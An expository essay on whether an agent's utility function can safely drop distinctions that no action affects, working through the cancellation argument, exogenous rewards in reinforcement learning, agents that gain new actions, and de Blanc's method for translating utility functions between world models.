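# Can a utility function safely drop distinctions that no action can affect?

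## The question and the argument for dropping a distinction

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know for certain what will come of each choice. Its central tool is the utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. No utility function registers every difference between outcomes. A commuter's may depend on whether the bus arrives late but not on its number plate. An agent that revises its picture of the world must settle which differences between states its utility function should still register. A common argument for leaving some out is that a difference no action can affect cancels out of every comparison between actions, so the agent can drop it without ever choosing differently. The algebra behind this argument is short and valid, but how widely the argument applies depends on its assumptions and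 on not confusing differences that are impossible to affect with those that are impossible to observe.

### Expected utility

One act can lead to several outcomes, so an agent needs a way to weigh them together. The standard method is to multiply each outcome's utility by its probability given the act, then add the results. For a utility function U and an act a, this sum is the act's expected utility, written E[U | a]. The agent should choose an act with the highest expected utility.

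The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it leaves the walker dry but encumbered in any weather, which has utility 5. Leaving it at home has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not. The expected utility of carrying the umbrella is 5, and that of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should carry it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the utilities are 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Adding the same constant to every utility, however, never alters a choice. Adding 100 to each utility in the first version gives expected utilities of 105 and 104, which still differ by 1.

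Many problems require a series of choices, with new information arriving between them. The agent then chooses a policy, a complete plan that specifies what to do after every possible observation. "Carry the umbrella if the sky is grey at noon, otherwise leave it" is a simple policy. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action, so a policy can include random choices. Policies have expected utilities, just as single acts do.

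### Why an agent would simplify its world model

To find the probabilities of outcomes, an agent needs a world model, which is the set of states it thinks possible and the rules for how actions change them. Some authors call this an ontology. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that AI researchers have no agreed definition of a world model. It proposes defining one as a compression of how the physical world changes from state to state, built with finite computing resources. Zhu's broader definition includes any learned representation of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Under both definitions, a world model leaves things out by design.

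Limited computing power is one reason to leave out more. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, consider the simulated world in which an engineer might test a simple robot. The engineer could in principle simulate the quantum dynamics of the whole planet, but no computer could run the simulation, and most of it would be irrelevant, since it would include places the robot cannot reach and detail too fine to affect it. The same reason applies to an agent's own model. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that large state spaces make learning and planning computationally intractable. The usual remedy, state abstraction, replaces many detailed states with fewer coarse ones and is meant to preserve whatever matters for decisions.

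Sometimes an agent must drop a distinction because its new, better model lacks it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent with a classical model of physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. Its utility function now refers to things that its model does not contain. De Blanc proposes translating the function by matching old states to new ones that behave similarly. Any such translation would be easier if the agent knew in advance that it could drop some distinctions.

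### Merging states that give the same predictions

The most common test for merging states is whether they give the same predictions. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, a founding paper of modern control theory, describes the state of a system as the least one must know about its past to work out how that past affects the future. Two pasts that lead to the same future can then be treated as one state. Brodu (2011), in *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States*, treats them this way because no later observation could reveal which of the two had occurred.

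Brodu also notes that his use of these groups for decisions assumes that making a decision does not modify the system. That is reasonable for a weather forecaster but not for a doctor deciding whether to give a drug, because two patients with the same prospects untreated may respond quite differently to treatment. An agent that acts on the world therefore needs a stricter test, under which two states are predictively equivalent only if they give the same probabilities for all future observations under every course of action.

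Suppose a drinks machine has a hidden drum that sits on the left or the right. From either position, pressing the button has a 0.9 probability of delivering a drink and swinging the drum to the other side. With probability 0.1, the machine jams for good and delivers nothing. If nobody presses the button, nothing changes. A full model has three states: ready with the drum on the left, ready with the drum on the right, and jammed. Both ready states give the same chance of a drink and the same chance that the machine stays ready, whatever the customer does. Merging them into a single "ready" state gives a two-state model that yields the same forecasts of drinks and jams as the three-state model.

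Rosas and colleagues call a merger of this kind a bisimulation and set two conditions on it. For every action, the merged states must have the same probability of producing each outcome and the same probability of leading into each group of merged states. They prove that merging under these conditions preserves the relation between actions and outcomes. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the most extensive form of a related merger, which groups all states that have the same expected sequence of outcomes for each sequence of actions.

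Whether such a merger is harmless depends on where the utility comes from. Rosas and colleagues allow the outcome to include a reward signal the agent receives, and Zhang and colleagues allow a reward among the observations. If the agent cares only about that reward, the merger is harmless, because states that lead to different rewards are not predictively equivalent and so stay separate. But if the owner of the drinks machine cares where the drum sits, the owner cannot express that preference in the smaller model, even though pressing the button moves the drum.

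### Unobservable and unaffectable distinctions

A distinction is unobservable if it changes no observation the agent could ever make, and unaffectable if the probability of each alternative is the same whatever the agent does. Neither property implies the other, so all four combinations are possible.

| | Affectable | Unaffectable |
|---|---|---|
| **Observable** | Whether the kitchen light is on | Whether it rains tomorrow |
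| **Unobservable** | Whether an untraceable gift helps a stranger | What a Roman baker ate one morning, if no trace of the meal survives |

The cancellation argument concerns the right-hand column, including observable things such as the weather. Merging predictively equivalent states removes the bottom row, including things that the agent's actions change. The two procedures remove the same thing only in the bottom right-hand cell.

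The gift works as an example here only if nobody could trace it, even in principle. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a donor in Dominica who gives money to an anti-malaria charity to save someone in Africa, and who will probably never see the result. Somebody else could still measure that result, so it is observable.

Control engineers have long used a similar fourfold division. Friedland's textbook chapter *Controllability and Observability* works through a system with four internal variables, one for each combination of affected or unaffected by the input and visible or invisible in the output. Only the variable that is both affected and visible contributes to the relation between input and output, so an experimenter with no other evidence would think the system had only one internal variable. Kalman established the general result for linear systems.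 (The engineers' term "controllable" is stronger than "affectable" because it requires that the input can steer the system from any state to any other in finite time.) Friedland notes that the missing parts can still matter. An engineer can often ignore an uncontrollable part if it is stable, but if it is unstable, a small disturbance can grow without limit, with disastrous results.

The two procedures conflict over affectable but unobservable distinctions, as the statistician Leonard Savage's omelet problem shows. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unexamined. Savage counted throwing away a good egg and throwing away a rotten one as different outcomes. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, treats them as one, because a cook who never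 looks cannot perceive the difference.

Yet the cook's choice does affect whether a good egg goes to waste. Suppose the sixth egg is as likely to be good as rotten. A six-egg omelet has utility 10, a five-egg omelet 8 and a ruined omelet 0. Washing the saucer subtracts 2, and wasting a good egg subtracts 3. The expected utility is then 7 for using the saucer, 6.5 for throwing the egg away and 5 for breaking it into the bowl, so the cook should use the saucer. If the utility function drops the unobservable distinction between throwing away a good egg and throwing away a rotten one, the expected utility of throwing the egg away rises to 8, and the cook should do that instead.

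Kosoy notes that a gentler option is to replace a reward the agent cannot perceive with its expected value given what the agent knows. This keeps every expected utility the same. In the kitchen example, throwing the egg away would score 6.5, which simplifies the model while still counting the waste.

A separate argument for ignoring distinctions that no observation can reveal is based on learning. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent has two hypotheses about which action earns a reward, and nothing it could observe would help it tell which is correct. The best action depends on which hypothesis is correct, so the agent can't learn what to do from experience. Kosoy proposes to avoid such problems by assigning rewards only to states defined by their observable consequences. That may well be sensible for an agent that has to learn its task. But the action in the example does change the reward,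 so the cancellation argument doesn't support the proposal.

### The cancellation argument

The argument starts from a utility function that is a sum. Utility is additive when it is a sum of parts, each depending on only one portion of the world. Write U = V + W, where V depends on the portion that the agent's acts can affect and W, the background term, depends only on what they cannot. For any act a,

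E[U | a] = E[V | a] + E[W | a] = E[V | a] + E[W].

The first step uses the fact that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The second uses the assumption that no act changes the probabilities of W, so that its expectation is the same number whichever act the agent chooses. Subtracting the corresponding line for another act b gives

E[U | a] − E[U | b] = E[V | a] − E[V | b].

W has disappeared, and an agent that maximises V alone will rank all its acts exactly as an agent that maximises U does.

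Suppose one act makes V equal to 3 and another makes it equal to 5, while W is equally likely to be 0 or 100. The expected value of W is 50, so the expected totals are 53 and 55, and the gap is 2 whether or not W is included. This is true even though W is far larger than anything the agent can influence, and it remains true if V and W are correlated. For example, if the better act yields a V of 10 when W is 0 and a V of 0 when W is 100, its average V is still 5 and its expected total is still 55.

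This resembles adding a constant to every utility, except that W varies between outcomes and only its expectation is the same for every act. An agent may therefore have strong hopes or fears about W but no reason to let it influence a choice. The result lets the agent remove W only from its utility function. If the fact behind W carries information about V, that fact has to stay in the world model. The same cancellation applies to policies, and for problems with many steps it is a theorem.

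The derivation needs four assumptions.

1. No available policy shifts the probabilities of W. Small shifts count. Raising the chance of the 100 from 50% to 52% adds 2 to the expected value of W, as much as the whole gap between the two acts above. Friedland draws a useful contrast here between two carts joined by a spring, whose centre of mass no internal force can ever move, and a balanced electrical bridge, in which one voltage escapes control only while the balance is exact. What counts as shifting a probability is also in dispute, since the main rival decision theories define the probability of an outcome given an act in different ways.

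2. Utility is additive. The walker's utility function is not, although the walker cannot affect the rain. Carrying the umbrella gains 5 when it rains and loses 5 when it does not, so no sum of one number for the umbrella and another for the weather can reproduce the figures. Some theories of value have the same feature on a larger scale. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) examines theories on which the better of two outcomes can depend on the welfare of people whom the choice does not touch.

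3. The expectations are finite. Suppose W is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Every possible value is finite, but each contributes 1 to the expectation, and the sum has no limit. Both acts then have an infinite expected total, and subtracting one infinity from another does not give 2 or any other definite number.

4. The set of possible actions stays fixed. Karni treats a state as a list of what would result from each available action, so a new action splits every old state into several, one for each result that the new action might have. A difference that no earlier action could affect may be one that the new action does affect, and the earlier calculation gives no assurance about it.

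## A reward that the agent cannot influence

All four assumptions hold by construction in a class of problems from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. For this class, Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) proved in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can drop the part of its reward that it cannot influence and still find a policy that is optimal for the full reward.

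### Decision processes with an exogenous part

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a rule for the reward at each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. The agent acts for a number of steps, called the horizon, and its utility is the sum of its rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, because the agent multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

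A commuter drives to work each morning by the motorway or a back road. The motorway takes 20 minutes when the city's traffic is light and 45 when it is heavy, while the back road always takes 30. Heavy traffic also brings smog, which the commuter dislikes as much as ten extra minutes of driving, whichever road they take. Each morning's traffic is the same as the previous morning's with probability 0.8, and the commuter's own car does not affect it.

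The traffic here is exogenous, the field's word for unaffectable. Dietterich and colleagues split each state into an exogenous part x and an endogenous part e, and require that for every action a

P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) × P(e′ | e, x, a),

where the primes mark the next state. The first factor contains neither a nor e, so neither the action nor anything it has changed can alter the course of x. The second factor does contain x. Influence may run from the exogenous part to the endogenous part, as when traffic delays a car, but never back.

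The reward must also split into r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a). For the commuter, r_exo is the reward from smog, which is 0 when traffic is light and −10 when it is heavy, and r_end is minus the number of minutes spent driving. Traffic appears in both parts because it brings the smog and determines how long the motorway takes.

### The theorem and its proof

Let V(e, x; h) be the highest expected total reward that the agent can obtain from state (e, x) with h steps left. The Bellman equation, the basic equation of the field, gives this value in terms of the value with one step fewer:

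V(e, x; h) = max over a of { m_exo(x) + m_end(e, x, a) + γ E[V(e′, x′; h − 1)] }.

Here m_exo and m_end are the mean rewards, and the expectation is over the next state given a. Dietterich and colleagues prove that V(e, x; h) = V_exo(x; h) + V_end(e, x; h), where

V_exo(x; h) = m_exo(x) + γ E[V_exo(x′; h − 1)],

V_end(e, x; h) = max over a of { m_end(e, x, a) + γ E[V_end(e′, x′; h − 1)] }.

The equation for V_exo does not maximize over actions, because no action affects the exogenous reward. The equation for V_end is the Bellman equation of a smaller problem that leaves out the exogenous reward.

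The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With one step left, the agent picks the action with the largest m_exo(x) + m_end(e, x, a). Adding the same number to every option raises the maximum by that number, so

V(e, x; 1) = m_exo(x) + max over a of m_end(e, x, a),

which is V_exo(x; 1) + V_end(e, x; 1).

Now suppose that the split holds with h − 1 steps left. Replace V(e′, x′; h − 1) in the Bellman equation by V_exo(x′; h − 1) + V_end(e′, x′; h − 1). The expectation of this sum is the sum of two expectations, and the first of them involves only x′, whose probabilities P(x′ | x) are the same for every action. That expectation is therefore another constant, which can move outside the maximum along with m_exo(x):

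V(e, x; h) = m_exo(x) + γ E[V_exo(x′; h − 1)] + max over a of { m_end(e, x, a) + γ E[V_end(e′, x′; h − 1)] }.

The first two terms are V_exo(x; h) and the third is V_end(e, x; h), which completes the proof.

Because V_exo does not depend on the policy, any policy that is optimal for the smaller problem is optimal for the full one. Running the same induction for a fixed policy, without the maximum, shows that the exogenous reward adds the same amount to the value of every policy. Removing it therefore preserves the whole ranking of policies, not only which policies are optimal.

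The split holds in the commuter example. Suppose traffic is heavy today, two mornings remain and there is no discounting. With the smog included, the best choice is the back road on a heavy morning, worth −40, and the motorway on a light one, worth −20. The expected total is −40 + 0.8 × (−40) + 0.2 × (−20) = −76. Computed separately, the smog is worth −10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −18 and the driving −30 + 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × (−20) = −58, which add up to the same −76. The commuter's best choices are the same with the smog left out.

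### Why removing the reward can speed up learning

If an agent already knew every probability, dropping the exogenous reward would only save it some arithmetic. A learning agent has more to gain, because it estimates the value of its actions from the rewards it receives, and an exogenous reward adds noise to them. For example, a low reward one morning may be due to a bad choice of road or just to smog, which the agent can't affect.

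To measure the gain, Dietterich and colleagues consider an agent that estimates the value of a fixed policy by averaging the total reward over many trials. Chebyshev's inequality bounds how often an average strays far from its expected value. It implies that Var/(δε²) trials are enough to bring the estimate within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, where Var is the variance of the total reward in one trial. If the total endogenous reward has variance 25 and the estimate must be within 1 unit with 95% probability, the bound is 500 trials. Adding an independent exogenous reward with variance 75 raises it to 2,000.

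If the two parts are not independent, however, removing the exogenous reward can make learning slower, even though the best policy stays the same. Let X be the exogenous total and N the endogenous total. The variance of their sum is Var(X) + Var(N) + 2 Cov(X, N), so dropping X lowers the bound exactly when Var(X) > −2 Cov(X, N). Suppose N is 10 whenever X is 0, and 0 whenever X is 10, each with probability 1/2. The sum is always 10, so a single trial reveals it. Without X to cancel the variation in N, the agent sees 10 on some trials and 0 on others, and needs many trials to estimate the average of 5.

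In 2018 the team tested these predictions with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. Every learner saw the entire state. At first they all trained on the full reward while the experimenters recorded what happened. Two algorithms, one global and one stepwise, then searched the records for combinations of variables that the actions seemed not to influence. A regression predicted the reward from those combinations, and some learners then trained only on the part of the reward that the regression did not predict.

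The main test used a simulator built by stitching together segments of five days of hourly data from a mobile phone network with 105 cells. Each learner set the signal threshold at which a phone could switch to another frequency band. The reward was minus the percentage of users with low bandwidth, which depends heavily on how many people are using the network. Learners with the reduced reward converged in 165 steps. By then the learner with the full reward had made 73% of their improvement, and it needed another 90 steps to catch up.

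A second test deliberately broke the covariance condition by setting the exogenous variance at 0.235, below the threshold of 0.388. As predicted, a learner given the true endogenous reward was slower than one given the full reward. Learners using the two search algorithms kept pace with the full-reward learner because the algorithms had found additional exogenous variation that the designers had not known about. In a third test, with 15 exogenous and 15 endogenous variables, learners using either search algorithm learned substantially faster than the full-reward learner. The second and third tests ended long before Q-learning could have found the optimal policy, so they are evidence about learning speed but not about the learners' final policies.

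The theorem requires that the agent have no influence on the exogenous variables, but the search algorithms are less strict. In the main experiments, they accepted a combination of variables as exogenous if a measure of its correlation with the actions and the remaining variables fell below 0.05. A variable that the agent influences slightly could therefore pass, although even small shifts in it can matter.

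### Dropping a variable from the reward but keeping it in the model

The theorem permits the agent to drop r_exo but not x, which still appears in the endogenous reward and in the probabilities of the endogenous state. The commuter therefore loses nothing by ignoring the smog, but still needs to track the traffic, which in the long run is heavy on half of all mornings. A commuter who stopped tracking it would expect the motorway to take 32.5 minutes on average, so would always choose the back road and drive for 30 minutes a day. Checking the traffic first reduces the average to 25 minutes, which saves five minutes a day.

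*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) describes a dam operator who must meet daily demand without letting the reservoir overflow. Tomorrow's level is today's level plus the natural inflow minus the water released. The operator cannot control the inflow, but how much to release depends on it. If a reservoir with a capacity of 100 units holds 80 and the operator expects an inflow of 30, the operator must release at least 10. If the operator expects no inflow, releasing 10 may leave too little for a dry week.

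The example also shows how easily a variable can stop being exogenous. Evaporation reduces the net inflow and depends on the water's surface area, which in most reservoirs changes with the level. Maran and colleagues therefore assume nearly vertical walls and negligible evaporation. They also treat share prices as exogenous for a small investor. They cite earlier work showing that, under mild assumptions, a model can represent a trader's effect on prices as a change in the reward and leave the price process unaffected. The effect is then part of the endogenous reward, which the agent may not drop.

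Their main result bounds regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning, compared with following the best policy from the start. For a standard algorithm, the leading term in the bound grows with the square root of the product of three numbers: exogenous states, endogenous states and actions. Their algorithm assumes that the agent already knows how the endogenous part responds to its actions, and only the number of exogenous states remains under the root. With 100 endogenous states and 5 actions, this makes the leading term smaller by a factor of √500, or about 22, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on the exogenous states. In this setting, the agent only has to learn how the variables it cannot affect behave.

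Such variables are also convenient to learn about. The rain falls whatever the operator does, so the operator never has to try an unpromising action just to learn about the weather. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) relies on this to study agents that always take the action that currently looks best. Stored histories of exogenous variables can also be reused. *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (2026) replays them to evaluate policies, much as a shop might test a new ordering rule against last year's demand. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) accordingly keeps demand, cost and price in the state, although it counts price as exogenous only when the agent does not set it.

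Other researchers use "exogenous" in a stricter sense, under which the variable can also be dropped from the model. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022), exogenous factors evolve independently of the agent and affect neither the reward nor the endogenous factors. *CF-JEPA* (2026), a method for learning control from images, chooses actions using only the controllable part of the state, on the assumption that the controllable and uncontrollable parts evolve entirely separately. Ignoring the uncontrollable part is reasonable when it is moving scenery behind a robot, but for the reservoir it would mean releasing water without regard to the rain. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) labels uncontrollable variables that affect the reward and the future controllable state separately from those that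 affect neither.

A variable may have to stay in the model as evidence even if it has no effect on what actions achieve. For example, a commuter who can't see the motorway from home may need the smog to judge how heavy the traffic is.

Calling a variable exogenous does not by itself show that any distinction can be dropped. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions can take the exogenous form, if all chance events are treated as settled in advance. For the drinks machine with the hidden drum, a list of random numbers could fix whether each press of the button would jam it. No press changes the list, so the list is exogenous. But people care only about the drinks and jams that result from pressing the button, so the exogenous reward is zero and the theorem removes nothing.

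### A constant reward when the agent can stop

The simplest exogenous reward is a constant c at every step. Over a fixed number of steps, it adds the same total to every policy's return. If the agent can end the episode, the constant reward adds c times the expected number of steps, which the agent can influence.

Suppose an agent can finish in one step for a reward of 5, or work for three steps at 1 each. It prefers to finish at once, since 5 is more than 3. Now add 2 to the reward at every step. Finishing at once yields 7 and working yields 9, so the preference reverses. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the added reward is not exogenous. The agent receives it only while the episode continues, which depends on the agent's actions. If the agent received the extra 2 for all three steps, even after finishing, the totals would be 11 and 9, which restores the original gap.

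The same problem could have arisen in a test that Dietterich and colleagues ran on a small road network. For each road segment, a car earned a reward that was larger for quicker segments, plus the current traffic level. Reaching the destination led back to the start, so the driving never ended and the traffic term did not affect which route was best. If each trip had ended on arrival, a car facing a steady traffic level of 2 would have collected 4 from that term on a route with two segments and 8 on a route with four. This would have given the car a reason unrelated to speed to take more segments.

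In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found a more drastic version in the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run. The probabilities such an agent assigns to its possible next observations may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, after which the agent neither observes nor acts. They prove that for an agent maximising expected reward, this kind of death has the same value as entering a permanent state with reward 0.

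Two further theorems concern a version of the agent that knows its true environment. If no reward is negative and some action has a nonzero value, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it always takes such an action when there is one. For example, an agent that can expect an average reward of 0.3 per step prefers living to death, which is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth −0.7 but leaves death at 0, so the agent now prefers death. This reversal doesn't happen if the designers put an explicit death state into the model and subtract 1 from its reward too, because the agent then compares −0.7 with −1. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a safeguard, with an agent that would end itself once it became capable enough to be dangerous, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would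 itself be a safety risk.

### Idle terms in an average of utility functions

An agent may have to combine several utility functions, perhaps because it serves several people or is unsure which function is right. Utility functions have no common unit, so one simple method is to rescale each so that its worst possible outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1, then take a weighted average. A term in one function that no action can affect can still change the result.

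Suppose the commuter drives with a passenger, and they agree to weight the driver's utility at 0.6 and the passenger's at 0.4. On a morning with light traffic, the motorway is worth 10 more than the back road to the driver. The passenger cares only about the view and prefers the back road. After rescaling, the motorway scores 1 for the driver and 0 for the passenger, and the back road scores 0 for the driver and 1 for the passenger. The weighted average is 0.6 for the motorway and 0.4 for the back road, so they take the motorway.

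The driver also cares whether the local football team wins tonight, and a win is worth 30 points. The choice of road doesn't affect the match, but the driver's utility now ranges over 40 points, from the back road and a defeat to the motorway and a win. Rescaling shrinks the 10-point gap between the roads to 0.25, and its weighted contribution to 0.15. The passenger's preference still contributes 0.4, so they take the back road.

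The match still cancels from the average once the functions have been combined. The problem arises earlier, when the match helps to set the scale on which the driver's other preferences count. Dropping the match before rescaling therefore leads to the motorway, while dropping it afterwards leads to the back road.

The two could instead rescale by the range of expected utilities across the available roads. If a win has probability 1/2, the match adds 15 to the driver's expected utility on either road, so the driver's range is 10 with or without the match, and they choose the motorway either way. But the scale would then depend on which roads are open. A very slow third road would widen the driver's range and shrink the rescaled gap between the other two roads.

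## An agent that gains a new action after its utility was simplified

The cancellation argument and the theorem about exogenous rewards both assume that the agent's possible actions are fixed. But people gain new actions when they learn skills or buy tools, and robots gain them when engineers fit better arms. A new action may affect a distinction that no earlier action could, and an agent that has dropped that distinction from its utility function will choose as if it did not matter.

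### A clock in a sealed box

Suppose an agent looks after a house with a sealed, soundproof box in it. The box contains a clock that never needs winding and is equally likely to be running or stopped. The agent wants the clock to be running even though nobody will ever see it, so a running clock has utility 10 and a stopped clock has utility 0. The agent has no action that would open the box, start or stop the clock, or reveal whether it is running.

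The clock adds 5 to the expected utility of every act, so it doesn't affect which act the agent prefers. Because the two conditions are also predictively equivalent, the agent merges them into a single state, "there is a clock in the box", with utility 5.

Later, a shop offers a magnet that can start or stop the clock through the wall of the box. Under the original utility function, starting the clock raises the agent's expected utility from 5 to 10, so the agent should pay any price below 5. After the merger, the box has utility 5 whatever the agent does with the magnet, so the agent would pay nothing for the magnet. It would even stop the clock for a reward of 0.1, although under the original utility function this loses 5 in expected utility to gain 0.1.

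The result is the same whether the agent removed the clock's condition from its utility function alone or from its world model too. If it changed only the utility function, it can predict what the magnet would do to the clock but does not care. If it also changed the world model, it cannot describe the effect.

The agent will not regret the merger either. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, describes people who value warmth in the world for its own sake and then learn that heat is only the motion of particles. Some might respond by removing warmth from their values. They would then be consistent and have no wish to value warmth again, just as most people have no wish to start valuing paperclips. The agent with the merged states likewise has no reason to restore a distinction it no longer cares about.

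An extreme case comes from *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, a 2019 paper on agents that gain new actions in batches while the rest of the problem stays the same. In its formal model, the agent starts with no actions, so it can affect nothing. If it then dropped every distinction that no action could affect, it would discard its whole utility function before its first action arrived.

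### What a distinction is worth keeping for

The agent has to decide whether to merge the states while it still cares about the clock. Let q be the probability that it will later gain an action that can affect the clock. Let G be how much better it would then do with the distinction than without it, measured by its original utility function. If keeping the distinction lowers that utility by k, it is worth keeping when qG > k.

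With a free magnet, G is 5. If q is 0.01, the agent should keep the distinction as long as keeping it costs less than qG = 0.05. If the magnet costs 2, G falls to 3 and the limit falls to 0.03. If an agent without the distinction would have stopped the clock for a reward of 0.1, G with a free magnet is 10 − 0.1 = 9.9, and the limit is 0.099.

If the agent knows that a magnet might turn up, it could affect the clock all along. "Start the clock if a magnet turns up" is already one of its policies, and following it raises the probability that the clock is running from 0.5 to 0.505. That shift is worth 0.05, the same as before. The cancellation argument then fails because its first assumption, that no available policy shifts the probabilities, is false. The fourth assumption, that the set of actions is fixed, matters when the agent gains an ability that its model left out.

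An agent can still allow for discoveries that it cannot describe in advance. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) discusses a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility keeps the relative probabilities of the ones it already knew about. For example, if the agent learns that the clock may have rusted away and gives this a probability of 0.2, "running" and "stopped" get 0.4 each. Karni and Vierø developed one version of the rule for new outcomes and later extended it to agents that expect to become aware of things they cannot yet name. An agent might similarly set aside some probability for new abilities, though it would have little information for estimating G.

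The burden k depends on how the agent keeps the distinction. Twenty such boxes have 2^20, or just over a million, combinations of running and stopped clocks, which is a lot for a planner to consider one by one. But if the utilities of the clocks add up, the utility function needs only two numbers per box. The agent can also plan with the simplified version and store the original until its abilities change. For most agents, storing the original will take far fewer resources than always planning with every distinction.

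### Translating the original utility function again

A stored utility function is useful only if the agent can apply it to its current world model. The agent should translate the original function each time, because it can't undo earlier translation errors if it works from the latest version. In the example, the merged state has utility 5. If a later model separates running from stopped again, translating the merged version gives both states 5, while translating the original can give them 10 and 0.

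De Blanc worked out a translation method for models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent sends a motor symbol, such as "move left". The model then enters a new state, with probabilities that depend on the previous state and the motor symbol, and produces a sensor symbol, with probabilities that depend on the new state. The matrix T^x contains the transition probabilities for motor symbol x, and the matrix A contains the sensor probabilities. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 marks the new one.

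The translation is a stochastic map φ, which assigns to each new state a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities. To find φ, de Blanc also uses a map ψ in the other direction, from old states to new ones, and looks for the pair that comes closest to satisfying

ψ T₀^x φ = T₁^x and φ T₁^x ψ = T₀^x for every motor symbol x,

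A₀ φ = A₁ and A₁ ψ = A₀.

The first equation means that the agent can predict an action's effect in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, predicting the effect there and translating the result back. The second equation is the same with the models exchanged. The last two require a translated state to give the same sensor readings as the original state.

These equations seldom hold exactly, so de Blanc adds up the mismatches and searches for the maps with the smallest total. He measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. If an event is certain and the approximation gives it probability p, the divergence is −log p, which grows without limit as p approaches 0.

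De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Being at the right end has utility 1, and being anywhere else has utility 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

A simple hill-climbing program, which makes repeated small improvements from a random start, found several solutions. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and the cells next to the ends to their old counterparts. It matched the new middle cell to the two old interior cells with weights of 0.503 and 0.496. The translated utility is therefore 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as desired.

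The weights on the middle cell make no difference here because both old interior cells have utility 0. If the right one had utility 10 instead, the new middle cell would get 0.496 × 10, or about 5, which seems fair for a cell halfway between them.

Averaging is harder to defend for the clock. Suppose the old model has separate states for running and stopped, while the new one has a single state for the box. The map φ must give the new state weight p on running and 1 − p on stopped. Translating a running clock into the new model and back gives a clock that is running only with probability p, at a penalty of −log p. For a stopped clock, the penalty is −log(1 − p). The sum of the two is smallest at p = 1/2, so the box gets utility 5, even if the agent is 90% sure that the clock is running, which would give the box an expected utility of 9. The method compares only how the models behave and does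 not use the agent's beliefs about which state it is in.

No other method could recover the distinction from such a model. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines an exact linear translation as one that calculates the old model's features from the new model's features for every possible history. If two histories differ in an old feature but have identical new features, no calculation from the new features can give the correct old value for both.

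Adding detail to the new model does not solve the problem by itself. If both models have a running state and a stopped state, de Blanc's method can match running to either running or stopped. Both matches fit perfectly, because the two states behave alike and the method ignores labels by design. An agent that got the wrong match and then bought the magnet would use it to stop the clock.

The magnet's different effects don't break the tie, because the old model has no corresponding action to compare them with. De Blanc assumes that the sets of motor and sensor symbols never change, and leaves replacing sensors or motors as an open problem.

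A utility function can avoid the tie if it identifies what it values by description. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* discusses an agent meant to make as much diamond as possible. Its designers might write a program that searches the world model for carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and rerun it whenever the model changes. For the clock, a similar program could look for turning gears, but it would need a world model detailed enough to contain gears and a description that still made sense after a change in physics. Arbital calls the general difficulty the utility rebinding problem and reports that no formula for solving it is known.

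Suppose the agent learns that atoms are made of smaller particles but doesn't rebind its utility function, which recognises only fundamental atoms and gives the same number to every universe made of quarks. As Arbital points out, the agent will then behave exactly as if it thought such universes impossible. If it still assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a universe of fundamental atoms, it will choose all its actions for their effects in that universe.

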